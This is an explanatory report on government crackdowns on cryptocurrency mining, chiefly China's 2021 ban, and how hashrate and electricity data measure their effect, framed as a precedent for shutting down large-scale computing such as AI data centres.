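# Cryptocurrency mining crackdowns as precedents for shutting down large-scale computing

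## How mining works and how its size and location are measured

Cryptocurrency miners run computers that repeatedly guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle to win newly issued cryptocurrency. This uses a great deal of electricity. Since 2021, governments in China, Kazakhstan, Kosovo, Iran, Venezuela, Malaysia, Kuwait, Russia and parts of North America have tried to ban mining, cut its power or stop new sites from opening. Their attempts may help show what would happen if governments tried to shut down other large-scale computing, such as the data centres that train artificial intelligence (AI).

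Shutting down mining takes four steps. An authority orders miners to stop, utilities disconnect the sites they know about, inspectors look for sites that miners have hidden, and someone then has to keep the machines off, both at their original sites and wherever their owners move them. A government needs measurements to know whether these steps have worked. Mining is unusual in that outsiders can measure part of it without visiting any sites.

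### The puzzle and the machines

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, records payments in a public chain of blocks, each a batch of transactions. To add a block, a miner feeds a summary of it into a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a number between 0 and 2²⁵⁶ − 1. If the number falls below a set target, the block is valid and the miner collects new bitcoins and transaction fees. Otherwise, the miner changes a meaningless field in the summary and tries again. As Bowden, Keeler and colleagues explain in *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2018), one result gives no information about the next, so every guess requires a separate calculation. Checking a winning guess takes only one calculation. This system is called proof of work because a valid block is evidence that somebody made a very large number of guesses.

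Any processor can do the guessing, but some do far more of it per unit of electricity. According to Neumueller's *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (2023), miners began with the central processors of ordinary computers and by October 2010 had moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which were about six times as efficient; reprogrammable chips followed in 2011, and the first ASICs, chips built for one task, reached miners in 2013 and soon took over the industry. Other currencies stayed with GPUs by design, including Ethereum, the second-largest, until it gave up mining in September 2022 (George, Han and Salvo, *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, 2026). When a site shuts down, GPU owners can switch their chips to another currency or to different work, but owners of Bitcoin ASICs can do little with them except mine somewhere else.

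A modern mining machine draws about 3 kW, according to a November 2026 press release from the mining company 2Bminer, published by Teraz.sk as *Bitcoin od začiatku októbra stratil takmer štvrtinu hodnoty* (2026), though individual models vary. At 3 kW, a machine uses 72 kWh a day. A farm of 1,000 machines draws 3 MW and uses about 2,160 MWh in a 30-day month, excluding cooling. That is as much as 5,000 to 10,000 households use in a month if each consumes between 2,500 and 5,000 kWh a year. For the whole Bitcoin network, The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate by Neumueller of 190 TWh a year as of December 2025. This equals an average draw of nearly 22 GW, or about seven million 3 kW machines. The estimate is rough because it relies on a survey of firms with just over half of the world's mining capacity.

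### Why miners look for cheap power first

Electricity makes up more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs, according to the *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*. The firms surveyed paid a median price of $45 per MWh, or 4.5 cents per kWh. The report was published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a research group at the University of Cambridge's business school that is the main source of data on where mining happens.

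Miners measure capacity as hashrate, the number of guesses per second. A terahash (TH/s) is a trillion guesses per second, a petahash (PH/s) is 1,000 TH/s, and an exahash (EH/s) is 1,000 PH/s. In mid-November 2026, according to figures in the 2Bminer release, 1 PH/s earned $30.45 a day before costs. A machine running at 140 TH/s, Neumueller's figure for the 2022 flagship of the manufacturer Bitmain, therefore earned about $4.26 a day. If it draws 3 kW, its electricity costs $3.24 a day at the median price, which leaves about $1 for other costs and profit. Its earnings cover its electricity only up to a price of about 5.9 cents per kWh. At the average Slovak household price of 19.85 euro cents per kWh, a day's electricity costs €14.29, more than three times the machine's earnings.

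Mining needs little from a location besides electricity. The machines run in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions, and 2Bminer's chief executive claims that a satellite internet link is enough at some remote sites. Miners therefore go where power is cheap, and in China they were doing this well before any ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that in 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. Owners were trucking their machines from coal power to cheap hydropower and back every year. Subsidised or stolen electricity is very attractive for the same reason, and a miner who loses one supply has a strong reason to look for another.

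### Estimating the total from the puzzle

Anyone can estimate the whole network's hashrate, which can't be measured directly, from two public quantities: the puzzle difficulty recorded in each block and the time between blocks.

At difficulty 1, a valid hash begins with 32 zeros in binary, and on average it takes 2³² guesses (about 4.3 billion) to produce one, as Cook sets out in *bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026). Difficulty scales that number up in proportion, so a block at difficulty D takes D × 2³² guesses on average. If a block arrives every T seconds on average, the network's hashrate H is

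H ≈ D × 2³² / T

Bitcoin's software resets the difficulty, D, every 2,016 blocks to bring the average time between blocks, T, back towards ten minutes. When machines leave, blocks come more slowly until the next reset lowers D. The reverse happens when machines join.

For example, BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) uses data from the site's own Bitcoin node, a computer that stores and checks a copy of the chain. Between 14 and 27 November 2026 the difficulty was 134.82 trillion, so each block took about 5.79 × 10²³ guesses. Blocks arrived every 558 seconds (9 minutes 18 seconds) on average. Dividing the guesses per block by the seconds per block gives 1.038 × 10²¹ guesses per second, or 1,038 EH/s. Because the blocks had come too fast, the reset on 27 November raised the difficulty by 7.61%, to 145.09 trillion.

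Bitcoin Wiki's *Difficulty* estimates hashrate without block times by putting the current difficulty into the formula and setting T to 600 seconds. This gives the average hashrate for the period before the last difficulty reset, so it is a poor guide just after a crackdown. Cook points to a dip in the ratio of hashrate to difficulty in mid-2021, when Chinese machines shut down faster than the difficulty could adjust.

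Even with actual block times, the hashrate estimate is noisy over short periods. *Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains (draft)* (2017) treats the whole network as a single miner who reports only on finding a block, which at ten minutes a block means just 144 reports a day. *Entropy-Based Evidence for Bitcoin's Discrete Time Mechanism* (2026) derives that block arrivals follow a Poisson process, the standard model for rare independent events, because each guess is an independent trial with a tiny chance of success. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a day with 144 expected blocks has a standard deviation of 12 blocks, or about 8%. Even if no machine is switched on or off, the daily estimate will be off by more than 8% roughly one day in three, and by more than 16% one day in twenty.

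Averaging over more blocks reduces the error. The table applies the same rule to longer windows at a hashrate of 1,038 EH/s. It also converts one standard deviation into power draw, based on machines that each compute 140 TH/s and use 3 kW.

| Window | Expected blocks | Sampling error | In hashrate | In power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 144 | 8.3% | 86 EH/s | 1.9 GW |
| 3 days | 432 | 4.8% | 50 EH/s | 1.1 GW |
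| 7 days | 1,008 | 3.1% | 33 EH/s | 0.7 GW |
| 14 days | 2,016 | 2.2% | 23 EH/s | 0.5 GW |
| 30 days | 4,320 | 1.5% | 16 EH/s | 0.3 GW |

A long window also has a drawback, which Lopp describes in *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*. The true hashrate changes while the blocks accumulate, and the average smooths out the change. Bowden and colleagues also found errors in the blocks' timestamps. Of the first 500,000 blocks, 13,618 have a timestamp earlier than the previous block's, because miners' clocks are wrong or because mining software alters the time to get more guesses. These errors hardly matter over hundreds of blocks.

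Daily hashrate estimates are noisiest after a sudden shutdown, when a government would most want them. If half the machines stop overnight, about 72 blocks arrive the next day, and the sampling error rises from 8% to 12%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) cites a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, during China's crackdown. This is a single-day figure, so it is subject to that sampling error.

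### Assigning hashrate to countries

A block does not record where its miner is, so researchers rely on mining pools to estimate location. These services combine the work of many miners and share out the rewards. Miners join them because mining alone pays so irregularly. At the difficulty of late November 2026, a single machine of 140 TH/s would take about 140 years on average to find a block, and a farm of 1,000 such machines about seven weeks. A pool gives miners small, regular payments. To calculate these payments, the pool sets each miner an easier target than the network's and counts the hashes that meet it, which gives it a good estimate of every miner's hashrate. It also sees the IP address from which each miner connects.

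The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) built its mining map on those addresses. Each partner pool adds up its miners' hashrate by country, and in some cases by province, and sends CCAF only the totals, not the addresses. CCAF then combines the pools' figures and extrapolates to the whole network. Four pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry) took part at various times, and together they covered 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, depending on the period. The monthly series runs from September 2019 to January 2022.

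The method assumes that the partner pools' customers resemble other miners. CCAF put China's share at 46% in April 2021, when the sample covered about 35% of the network. The pools' data therefore placed about 16% of world hashrate in China, and CCAF extrapolated the rest. Without that assumption, China's true share could have been anything from 16% to 81%. CCAF concedes that pools with Chinese origins dominated the sample and that early versions of the map looked skewed towards China. However, George and colleagues compared CCAF's estimate of Chinese hashrate before the ban with the drop in the network's total after it, and the two were close. The extrapolation therefore seems to have been reasonably accurate, at least for China in 2021.

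CCAF also has to assume that an IP address shows where the machines are, which is the weaker assumption. A miner can connect through a proxy server or a virtual private network, and the pool then logs the relay's address. The data published in 2022 put 3.06% of world hashrate in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although CCAF knew of no meaningful mining in either. In ordinary times miners have a reason to connect directly, because a relay delays their messages and a block that reaches the network late may lose out to a rival's and earn nothing. George and colleagues rely on this argument, and it is probably good enough for sorting whole countries and provinces into mining and non-mining regions. But CCAF makes an exception for sudden shocks, especially bans, when hiding matters more to miners than losing a few blocks. China's reported share fell to zero in July and August 2021 but was above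 20% in September, too soon for anyone to have built the sites needed.

Since the last month covered by the map, CCAF's location figures have come from surveys of mining firms, and miners in hiding have no reason to respond. In its industry report, CCAF found 75.4% of surveyed activity in the United States but warned that keen participation by American firms had probably inflated the number.

### A hidden location and a visible total

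A miner can disguise its location with cheap software, but nobody can disguise a large fall in the network's total computing power, because the total is calculated from solved puzzles that anyone can check. Machines without electricity solve no puzzles, and only more mining can make up the loss. George and colleagues therefore call the network-wide figure "non-manipulable" and use it to test the map.

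The total still reveals only large changes. A farm of 1,000 machines running at 140 TH/s each contributes 0.14 EH/s, about one part in 7,000 of the network in November 2026. Over two weeks, chance alone moves the estimate as much as adding or removing 165,000 such machines would. China's ban was large enough to stand out from that noise, but a raid on a few warehouses, or even a complete ban in a small country, is not.

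A fall in hashrate can have causes other than a crackdown. On 24 November 2026 the network's hashrate was 8% below its level a year earlier, the first yearly decline since China's ban, according to the Turkish news report *Bitcoin ağındaki işlem gücü kritik seviyede*. No government had ordered the decline. The price of bitcoin had dropped to around $60,000, and owners were switching off old machines that no longer earned enough to cover their electricity bills. Total hashrate can also hold steady when one country loses machines, if new ones in another country replace them. Attributing a fall to a crackdown therefore requires the date of the order, some evidence that the power went off, and the price of bitcoin at the time.

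## China in 2021: how an order from Beijing became a power cut

In April 2021 China had about 46% of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity. By 20 June, authorities in all four of its main mining provinces had ordered miners to stop. The central government prompted these orders with a single phrase in a statement about financial policy. Provincial and local agencies turned the phrase into orders with deadlines, and electricity companies cut the power.

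### One phrase in Beijing

On 21 May 2021, Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the Financial Stability and Development Committee of the State Council, China's cabinet. According to the official English account, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), the committee discussed monetary policy, small banks, the stock market and the exchange rate. It also called for efforts to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin" as part of controlling financial risks. The account does not give a deadline, mention electricity or name an agency responsible for this.

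The phrase mattered because it came from the State Council, which had never targeted mining companies before, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. Its restrictions since 2017 had dealt with exchanges and fundraising. In 2018, according to China Daily, the state had only asked local governments to help mining companies leave the market. Some local governments continued to welcome them.

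The statement also led to action against payments. On 21 June the central bank called in Alipay and several of the country's largest banks over their services to cryptocurrency traders, citing the May meeting as its authority (People's Bank of China, *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*). The provinces, however, had to deal with the mining machines.

### Five orders in four weeks

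Three sources together give the dates and terms of the local orders: China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021), Forkast's *Hashrate drops as Chinese crypto mining ban extended to more provinces*, and George and colleagues.

| Place | Date in 2021 | Issued by | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 25 May | Development and Reform Commission | Eight measures against mining, covering industrial parks, data centres, private power plants and internet cafés |
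| Changji prefecture, Xinjiang | Deadline of 9 June | Prefecture government | Miners in the Zhundong area to stop by 2 p.m. |
| Qinghai | 8 or 9 June (accounts differ) | Department of Industry and Information Technology | All mining projects to close |
| Yunnan | 12 June | Energy Bureau | Miners' electricity use to be "rectified" by the end of June |
| Sichuan | 18 June | Development and Reform Commission and Energy Bureau | 26 listed sites to lose power by 20 June; utilities to search for others by 25 June |

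Inner Mongolia acted within four days of the meeting because it had been pushing miners out since the previous summer. Barrett (2021), in *A Chinese province powered 8% of all Bitcoin mining*, traces the earlier push to energy targets. In 2019 Inner Mongolia was the only region to miss the energy target Beijing had set for it, and its leaders were reprimanded. In August 2020 the region's industry department told the local grid company to end discounted electricity for 21 mining farms, including sites belonging to the machine manufacturer Bitmain and the state-owned China Telecom (The Block, *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region are set to face*, 2020).

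Accounts of its next step differ. Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) reports that in late February 2021 the authorities proposed to bar new projects and close the whole industry by the end of April. Barrett describes a ban in March that gave miners two months to leave. But George and colleagues describe the February document as a draft that left existing sites alone. The region issued eight more measures in May, so some sites had probably stayed open past the spring deadline.

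In Xinjiang, the order with the 2 p.m. deadline came from a prefecture, the level of government below the province, and applied to a single industrial area. It could still affect many machines because Xinjiang's miners were clustered together. Barrett reports that a blackout in April 2021 hit only four of the region's 61 counties but took about 35% of the world's hashrate offline.

Yunnan's order was the least clear. George and colleagues report that the Energy Bureau said it would cut miners' power and shut down firms that broke the new rules, but Forkast's *Bitcoin hashrate plunges as Chinese crypto mining crackdown hits Sichuan* describes a campaign against unauthorised electricity use. If the order covered only unauthorised use, a miner with a proper supply contract could have kept operating.

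### Sichuan's list of 26

Early in June, Sichuan's Energy Bureau called in the state-owned power companies to ask how many mining sites they supplied and how closing them would affect the hydropower business, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining*. On 18 June the bureau and the provincial Development and Reform Commission, the local branch of the national planning agency, issued a joint notice listing 26 sites.

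Forkast, relaying a Chinese outlet's unnamed sources, reports that the Sichuan subsidiary of State Grid, the national electricity company, had identified the 26. This is plausible because the Energy Bureau had asked the power companies for this information two weeks earlier.

The sites were easy to find because most were in "demonstration zones", industrial parks that Sichuan had created to use hydropower that would otherwise go to waste in the rainy season. According to The Block, miners in the zones had registered with the local government and paid a premium to it and to State Grid in return for a stable power supply. Feng and Borak report in *Bitcoin dreams dry up in China as country's last mining refuge falls* that officials had praised nine of the 26 as model enterprises. The province knew from their registration who these miners were and where they operated, and The Block suggests that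 registration may be why they were the first to lose power.

In the notice, the agencies told electricity companies to "screen, clean up and terminate" mining. Ye and Feng, in *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*, who obtained and verified a copy, explain what this required:

- State Grid's Sichuan branch had to shut down the 26 listed sites by Sunday 20 June.
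- Every electricity supplier had to investigate its other customers, cut off any miners immediately and report the results by 25 June.
- The Development and Reform Commission had to supervise the shutdown, track electricity use and report every day.

Local governments also had to search their areas and stop approving mining projects. The daily tracking gave the province a simple way to check that the utilities had cut the power, because a site without power should show no consumption.

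The deadline was two days away, which left little time for anyone to dispute the list. China Daily describes the 26 projects as "suspected" and says the province would close them once it had confirmed that they were mining. When Caixin asked the Energy Bureau about the documents on the Friday, the bureau replied that it was still checking whether they were genuine (*Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown*, 2021).

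### The last weekend

Caixin followed the shutdown at one of the 26, a two-floor warehouse in Heishui county with 80 employees and 80,000 machines. At 3 kW each, the machines would have drawn 240 MW, though many older models use less. The farm was built under a deal with a state-owned hydropower plant, and Caixin reported that it earned more than 90 million yuan ($14 million) over the six wettest months. Its manager switched it off at 9 p.m. on Saturday 19 June, a day before the deadline.

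Other sites shut down over the next day or so. China Daily puts the power cut in the early hours of Sunday, while an AFP report in Hong Kong Free Press puts it at midnight on Sunday. The network's hashrate fell by about a fifth between Friday and Sunday. A former miner told AFP that working groups had come to make sure owners had turned off and removed their machines. Removal made the shutdown harder to reverse, since a utility can restore power to a full warehouse in minutes. By 21 June villagers were loading machines onto trucks.

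Some of these machines had only just arrived. Caixin photographed equipment from Xinjiang reaching Heishui on 2 May. In June, the mining pool BTC.top told Forkast that it was concentrating its Chinese operations in Sichuan to use cheap rainy-season power. Miners had expected the province to spare them because their electricity came from dams instead of coal. After the notice, some owners started looking for sites abroad. The manager in Heishui planned to carry on at a smaller scale with old machines, arguing that the ban applied to companies, not individuals.

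### The small hydropower stations

State Grid could disconnect only the customers on its own network. Many mining farms in Sichuan and Yunnan bought electricity directly from small hydropower stations, over lines that bypassed the state grid. The Block describes this practice as common but of uncertain legality, and reports that Sichuan had created its demonstration zones partly to draw miners away from it.

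The notice dealt with these farms less directly. Forkast's sources said generating companies had to check their customers and stop supplying any miners. But China Daily describes the order for an immediate cut-off as applying to generators under central or provincial administration, which would exclude privately owned dams. City and county governments had to find the remaining sites. The Block questioned how thoroughly the state power companies would inspect farms they did not supply.

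The owners of small stations also had good reason to keep quiet, because the order came early in the rainy season, when they had the most surplus electricity to sell and the grid needed it least. George and colleagues found no fall in Sichuan's total electricity use after the ban, unlike in the other three main mining provinces, and they suggest hidden hydropower as one possible reason.

In September 2021, national regulators tried to stop small hydropower companies from selling electricity to miners. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) summarises a notice that specifically forbids these companies to supply miners through the grid or over private lines. The notice made the sales clearly illegal, but enforcing it still required finding the private lines.

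### Why the provinces complied

Local governments had courted miners because they brought investment and bought surplus power. The owner of the Heishui farm, who ran more than ten farms in Sichuan, was often a guest at government events. Yet the provinces turned against the industry within a month, for four main reasons.

Warnings about missed energy targets gave some provinces their own reason to act quickly against miners. Under a policy called "dual control", Beijing limits each province's total energy use and its energy use per unit of economic output. George and colleagues report that on 3 June 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency, sent its most serious warning to nine provinces that were missing their targets. Authorities in three of them, Qinghai, Xinjiang and Yunnan, moved against miners within ten days. The State Council's statement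 might have led to the same orders without the warnings.

Mining also employed very few people for the electricity it used. If the Heishui farm drew anything like 240 MW, it used about 3 MW for each of its 80 jobs. A province that needed to cut its electricity use quickly could do so with fewer layoffs in mining than in almost any other industry.

Provincial leaders also had their careers to consider. They depend on the Communist Party's central leadership for promotion, and the reprimand in Inner Mongolia had shown that missing an energy target could count against them. The September notice later explicitly added stopping new mining projects to the criteria for judging how well local governments save energy, as Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports.

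Finally, state ownership of the grid made compliance easy. A private utility might have defended its contracts or asked for compensation before it dropped a large customer. In Sichuan, the government sent its instructions directly to state-owned companies and gave them two days to act.

### Why Sichuan took longer

Sichuan issued its order 28 days after the State Council's statement. Inner Mongolia had taken 4 days, Xinjiang and Qinghai at most 19, and Yunnan 22. Sichuan had more to lose than the coal provinces, because miners bought hydropower that had few other buyers in summer. It was also not one of the nine provinces the NDRC had warned. The delay seems to have encouraged local officials to expect a gentle phase-out. On 17 June the city of Ya'an promised to end Bitcoin and Ethereum mining within a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Caixin. The next day, the province gave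 the listed sites until Sunday, 20 June, to shut down.

Sichuan had to close even the mines that ran on hydropower, which suggests that Beijing had aims besides cutting carbon emissions. The May statement treated mining as a financial risk, and later documents put more weight on energy. In November, NDRC spokeswoman Meng Wei gave both reasons and added that mining did little for industry or technology (Ouyang, 2021, *China to tighten virtual currency mining regulation*). Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps* (2021) adds concerns about fatal accidents in coal mines and the electricity supply for the coming winter. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most in May.

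### National rules and punitive prices

China issued its detailed national rules on mining only in September, after most of the large farms had shut. The NDRC and ten other bodies signed a notice on 3 September and published it on 24 September. It banned new mining projects, called for existing ones to close in an orderly way, and officially classed mining as an industry "to be eliminated". It also barred miners from government subsidies and bank finance, and prohibited companies from passing off mining as data-centre work.

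Ten bodies issued a separate notice, dated 15 September, that dealt mainly with trading. The People's Bank of China's English text, *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, declares cryptocurrency business illegal and makes provincial governments responsible for enforcement. It also commits the central bank and the internet regulator to improving the technology for tracking mining.

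The mining notice allowed a surcharge on miners' electricity, starting at 0.3 yuan per kWh, that provinces could raise. In November Meng said the NDRC was considering punitive prices for miners who used cheap household electricity. Forkast reports that Shanxi announced a surcharge of 1 yuan from 10 May 2022, and that Guizhou charged any farm it discovered 2 yuan (about 30 US cents) for every kWh the farm had used since it began operating.

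Guizhou's rate is more than six times the 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour that miners typically pay, and backdating makes it much harsher. An ordinary surcharge costs a hidden miner nothing until inspectors arrive, but Guizhou's rate also applies to the months before they do. A farm of 1,000 machines using 2,160 MWh a month would owe 4.3 million yuan for every month it had stayed hidden.

Courts added another risk by refusing to enforce mining contracts. In a case the Supreme People's Court published as a model in February 2023, a company sued for 5.3 million yuan in lost mining income after repeated power cuts at the site housing its machines. The court held the contract void and dismissed the claim.

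Shanghai extended the effort to ordinary data centres. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币"挖矿"行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), a notice on no-mining pledges, required every data-centre operator to check its own sites and its customers for mining and to return a signed pledge by 25 June 2022. The city would record each pledge, and whether the operator kept it, in a public credit database. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark against their credit record.

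### The official who hid a mining farm

The best-documented punishment of an official is that of Xiao Yi, Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, from 2015 to May 2021. In 2017 he led a delegation to Germany and helped arrange a $1.69 billion deal between a Fuzhou industrial zone, a local company and the mining firm Genesis Mining. The deal was officially for a supercomputing centre, but the project turned out to be a large mining farm (TechNode, 2021). Genesis and the local company later fought in court over the machines. TechNode repeats an industry rumour that this dispute helped prompt the national ban, but offers no other evidence for it.

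According to China Daily, the local company ran about 160,000 machines and used about 10% of Fuzhou's electricity between 2017 and 2020. After the state asked local governments in 2018 to ease miners out, Xiao had city departments invent statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use to conceal it. He also arranged loans, guarantees and other support worth more than 2.4 billion yuan. Citing a state television programme, Shen (2023) reports in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* that Xiao told the company to "put up a performance" as a big-data business when other officials came to inspect.

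The Party expelled Xiao in November 2021, the first time it had expelled an official over corruption linked to mining (Wang, in *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption*). He pleaded guilty the following year. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for taking more than 125 million yuan in bribes. He received six years for abuse of power, the charge that covered his help to the mining business (Cao (2023), in *Former adviser jailed for bribery*).

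Xiao's expulsion came five months after the provincial shutdowns, so fear of the same punishment can't explain why other officials complied in June. The expulsion did give them a reason not to protect miners afterwards. His case also shows a weakness in relying on local governments to report on themselves. Fuzhou's electricity meters recorded the farm's consumption for years, while the city's own departments falsified the figures that would have exposed the farm.

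## How fast China's mining capacity fell

Bitcoin's network lost more than half of its hashrate between early May and early July 2021, most steeply in the second half of June. Anyone can recalculate hashrate every few days, so it shows the speed of the fall. China's electricity statistics provide a separate estimate of how much power the mining provinces stopped using, but they are monthly, which is too coarse to show how fast it happened.

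### China's share before the ban

China's share of world hashrate was already shrinking before the effects of the ban appeared in the data. Rauchs reported that it fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%.

China's share fell mainly because miners elsewhere were expanding, while its own capacity changed little between January 2020 and May 2021. According to The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021), Bitcoin's difficulty fell in July 2021 to a level last seen in January 2020. That level corresponds to about 98 EH/s worldwide. Even with 75.5% of that total, China would have had 74 EH/s in January 2020. In May 2021 it had 70.9 EH/s, or 44% of the world total, according to Cambridge data reproduced on DSHR's Blog (2021).

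The ban reduced China's actual mining capacity. The Cambridge data show zero for July, which is probably too low, but analysts cited by The Economist (quoted on DSHR's Blog, 2021) thought that about 90% of Chinese mining had stopped.

### The fall in hashrate

Each difficulty reset reveals the average hashrate since the previous one, to within about 2%, when the new difficulty goes into the hashrate formula with T = 600 seconds. On 3 July the difficulty dropped from 19.93 trillion to 14.36 trillion, according to Hashrate Index's *The Hashrace Begins* (2021):

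14.36 × 10¹² × 2³² / 600 ≈ 1.028 × 10²⁰ guesses per second, or 102.8 EH/s

The mining pool F2Pool (2021) published almost the same average, 102.78 EH/s. The table shows the same calculation for the other resets that summer, using difficulties from The Block and Hashrate Index and percentage changes from Bitcoin Magazine.

| Period in 2021 | Difficulty set at its end | Average hashrate | Change from early May |
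|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks to 13 May | 25.05 trillion | 179 EH/s | – |
| 13 to 30 May | 21.05 trillion | 151 EH/s | −16% |
| 30 May to 13 June | 19.93 trillion | 143 EH/s | −20% |
| 13 June to 3 July | 14.36 trillion | 103 EH/s | −43% |
| 3 to 17 July | 13.67 trillion | 98 EH/s | −45% |

Bitcoin's mining difficulty fell by 27.94% on 3 July, the largest drop in its history. Blocks had been taking nearly 14 minutes each, so the preceding adjustment period lasted 19 days instead of 14.

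Some of the fall in May may have been unrelated to the ban. The second period in the table began eight days before the State Council's statement and ended five days after Inner Mongolia issued the first provincial order. Miners' yearly move from Xinjiang to Sichuan also began around then, and machines can't mine while they are being moved.

Weekly averages show the low point more clearly. Glassnode's *The Week On-chain (Week 25, 2021)*, a newsletter from a cryptocurrency data company, reports that the hash rate fell from about 155 to 125 EH/s in the two weeks to 20 June. BeInCrypto reports that the seven-day average time between blocks peaked at 1,033 seconds on 2 July. At the mining difficulty of the time, this implies a hash rate of about 83 EH/s, 54% below early May. About a week later, Glassnode's *The Week On-chain (Week 28, 2021)* put the fall from peak to trough at 55% and reported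 that the hash rate had already recovered to 39% below its peak.

The one-day low of 57.47 EH/s, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance dates to 27 June, would mean a fall of 68%. Glassnode's *The Week On-chain (Week 27, 2021)* (2021) counts only 58 blocks on a day it dates to 28 June, which at that day's difficulty implies almost exactly 57.47 EH/s. A network running at 83 EH/s would have found about 84 blocks, give or take 9. Chance alone would rarely produce a day this slow, so more machines than usual were probably off. But the slowest day of a summer is probably also slow partly by chance, so the weekly average is a better measure of the ban's effect.

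The price of bitcoin roughly halved between April and early July, but this probably had little effect on how many miners switched off. Hashrate Index reports that 1 TH/s earned about $0.23 a day just before the July reset. An old machine that used 100 joules per trillion guesses needed 2.4 kWh a day for each TH/s. At 4.5 cents per kWh, that electricity cost 11 cents, less than half of the $0.23 earned. Glassnode's *The Week On-chain (Week 26, 2021)* (2021) likewise found mining exceptionally profitable throughout 2021, because a shortage of chips had kept new competitors out.

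The size of the fall also suggests that the lost capacity was in China. The network's average hashrate dropped by 81 EH/s between early May and mid-July, somewhat more than the 71 EH/s that the Cambridge data attributed to China in May. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the drop in June alone was 38%, roughly China's earlier share.

Ethereum's hashrate also fell, by more than 20%, according to The Block's *Bitcoin, Ethereum hash rates start recovering as Chinese miners redeploy overseas*. The State Council had mentioned only bitcoin, but the local orders also shut GPU farms.

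### The fall in electricity use

To study how long China's own machines stayed off, George and colleagues compared monthly electricity consumption in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and Yunnan with consumption in China's 27 other provinces from January 2018 to July 2023. Hashrate can't show this, because machines that were restarted abroad soon made up the loss.

George and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in the mining provinces from May 2021 onwards and subtracted the change in the other provinces over the same months. This cancels out anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national economic slowdown. They also removed each province's normal seasonal pattern, its long-term trend and the effects of weather. The remaining difference is the effect of the ban, provided that nothing else changed in the mining provinces alone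 at the same time.

Electricity consumption fell by an estimated 1,170 GWh a month, or 5%, in the average mining province. Across the four provinces, the drop was 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59% of national consumption. Averaged over the 730 hours in a month, that is a continuous load of 6.4 GW, enough to run about 2.1 million machines of 3 kW each.

If 6.4 GW had powered the lost 71 EH/s, China's machines would have used 90 joules per trillion guesses on average. That is high for a mix of old and new machines, because Hashrate Index puts older ones at 60 to 100 joules and newer ones below that. Cooling and GPU farms would explain some of the excess, since both use power without adding to Bitcoin's hashrate.

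The electricity estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 669 GWh, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 2,480 GWh per province to a rise of about 140 GWh. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Two other results make a real fall more likely:

- George and colleagues repeated the comparison after weighting the other provinces to match the mining provinces' consumption before the ban. The fall was 1,039 GWh, significant at the 5% level.
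- Electricity generation from fossil fuels, a separate set of statistics, fell by 953 GWh a month per mining province, or 5.5%. This was also significant at the 5% level.

They then tested other explanations. Stricter COVID-19 lockdowns or a weaker local economy might have reduced consumption in the mining provinces, but an index of lockdown rules and satellite measurements of night-time light showed no such difference between the two groups of provinces. The central government's energy-saving warnings of June 2021 might also have affected other industries. The estimate stayed between 1,127 and 1,247 GWh when they allowed for these factors, separately or together. Consumption in the two groups had also followed parallel trends before the ban.

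Another regression, which adds American states, has a coefficient of −1,692 GWh for China's mining provinces. In the equation, this is the difference between the effects in China's and America's mining regions, though George and colleagues treat it as the fall in each Chinese province. The American effect was a rise of 419 GWh, so the estimated fall in each Chinese province is 1,273 GWh, close to the main result.

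The estimates for individual provinces are harder to reconcile with what is known about mining.

| Province | Change in monthly consumption | As continuous load |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | −2,867 GWh | −3.9 GW |
| Yunnan | −1,738 GWh | −2.4 GW |
| Xinjiang | −444 GWh | −0.6 GW |
| Sichuan | +354 GWh (not significant) | +0.5 GW |

Inner Mongolia accounts for most of the combined fall, although Barrett put its share of the world's Bitcoin mining at only 8%. Xinjiang had nearly 36%, according to Cambridge estimates quoted by Fortune (2021), yet its electricity consumption fell by less than a sixth as much as Inner Mongolia's. Part of Inner Mongolia's fall may therefore have come from other industries. The region was already under pressure to save power, but the check for the June 2021 warnings does not cover it because it was not among the nine provinces warned. Without Inner Mongolia,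 the combined fall would be 1,827 GWh a month, or 2.5 GW.

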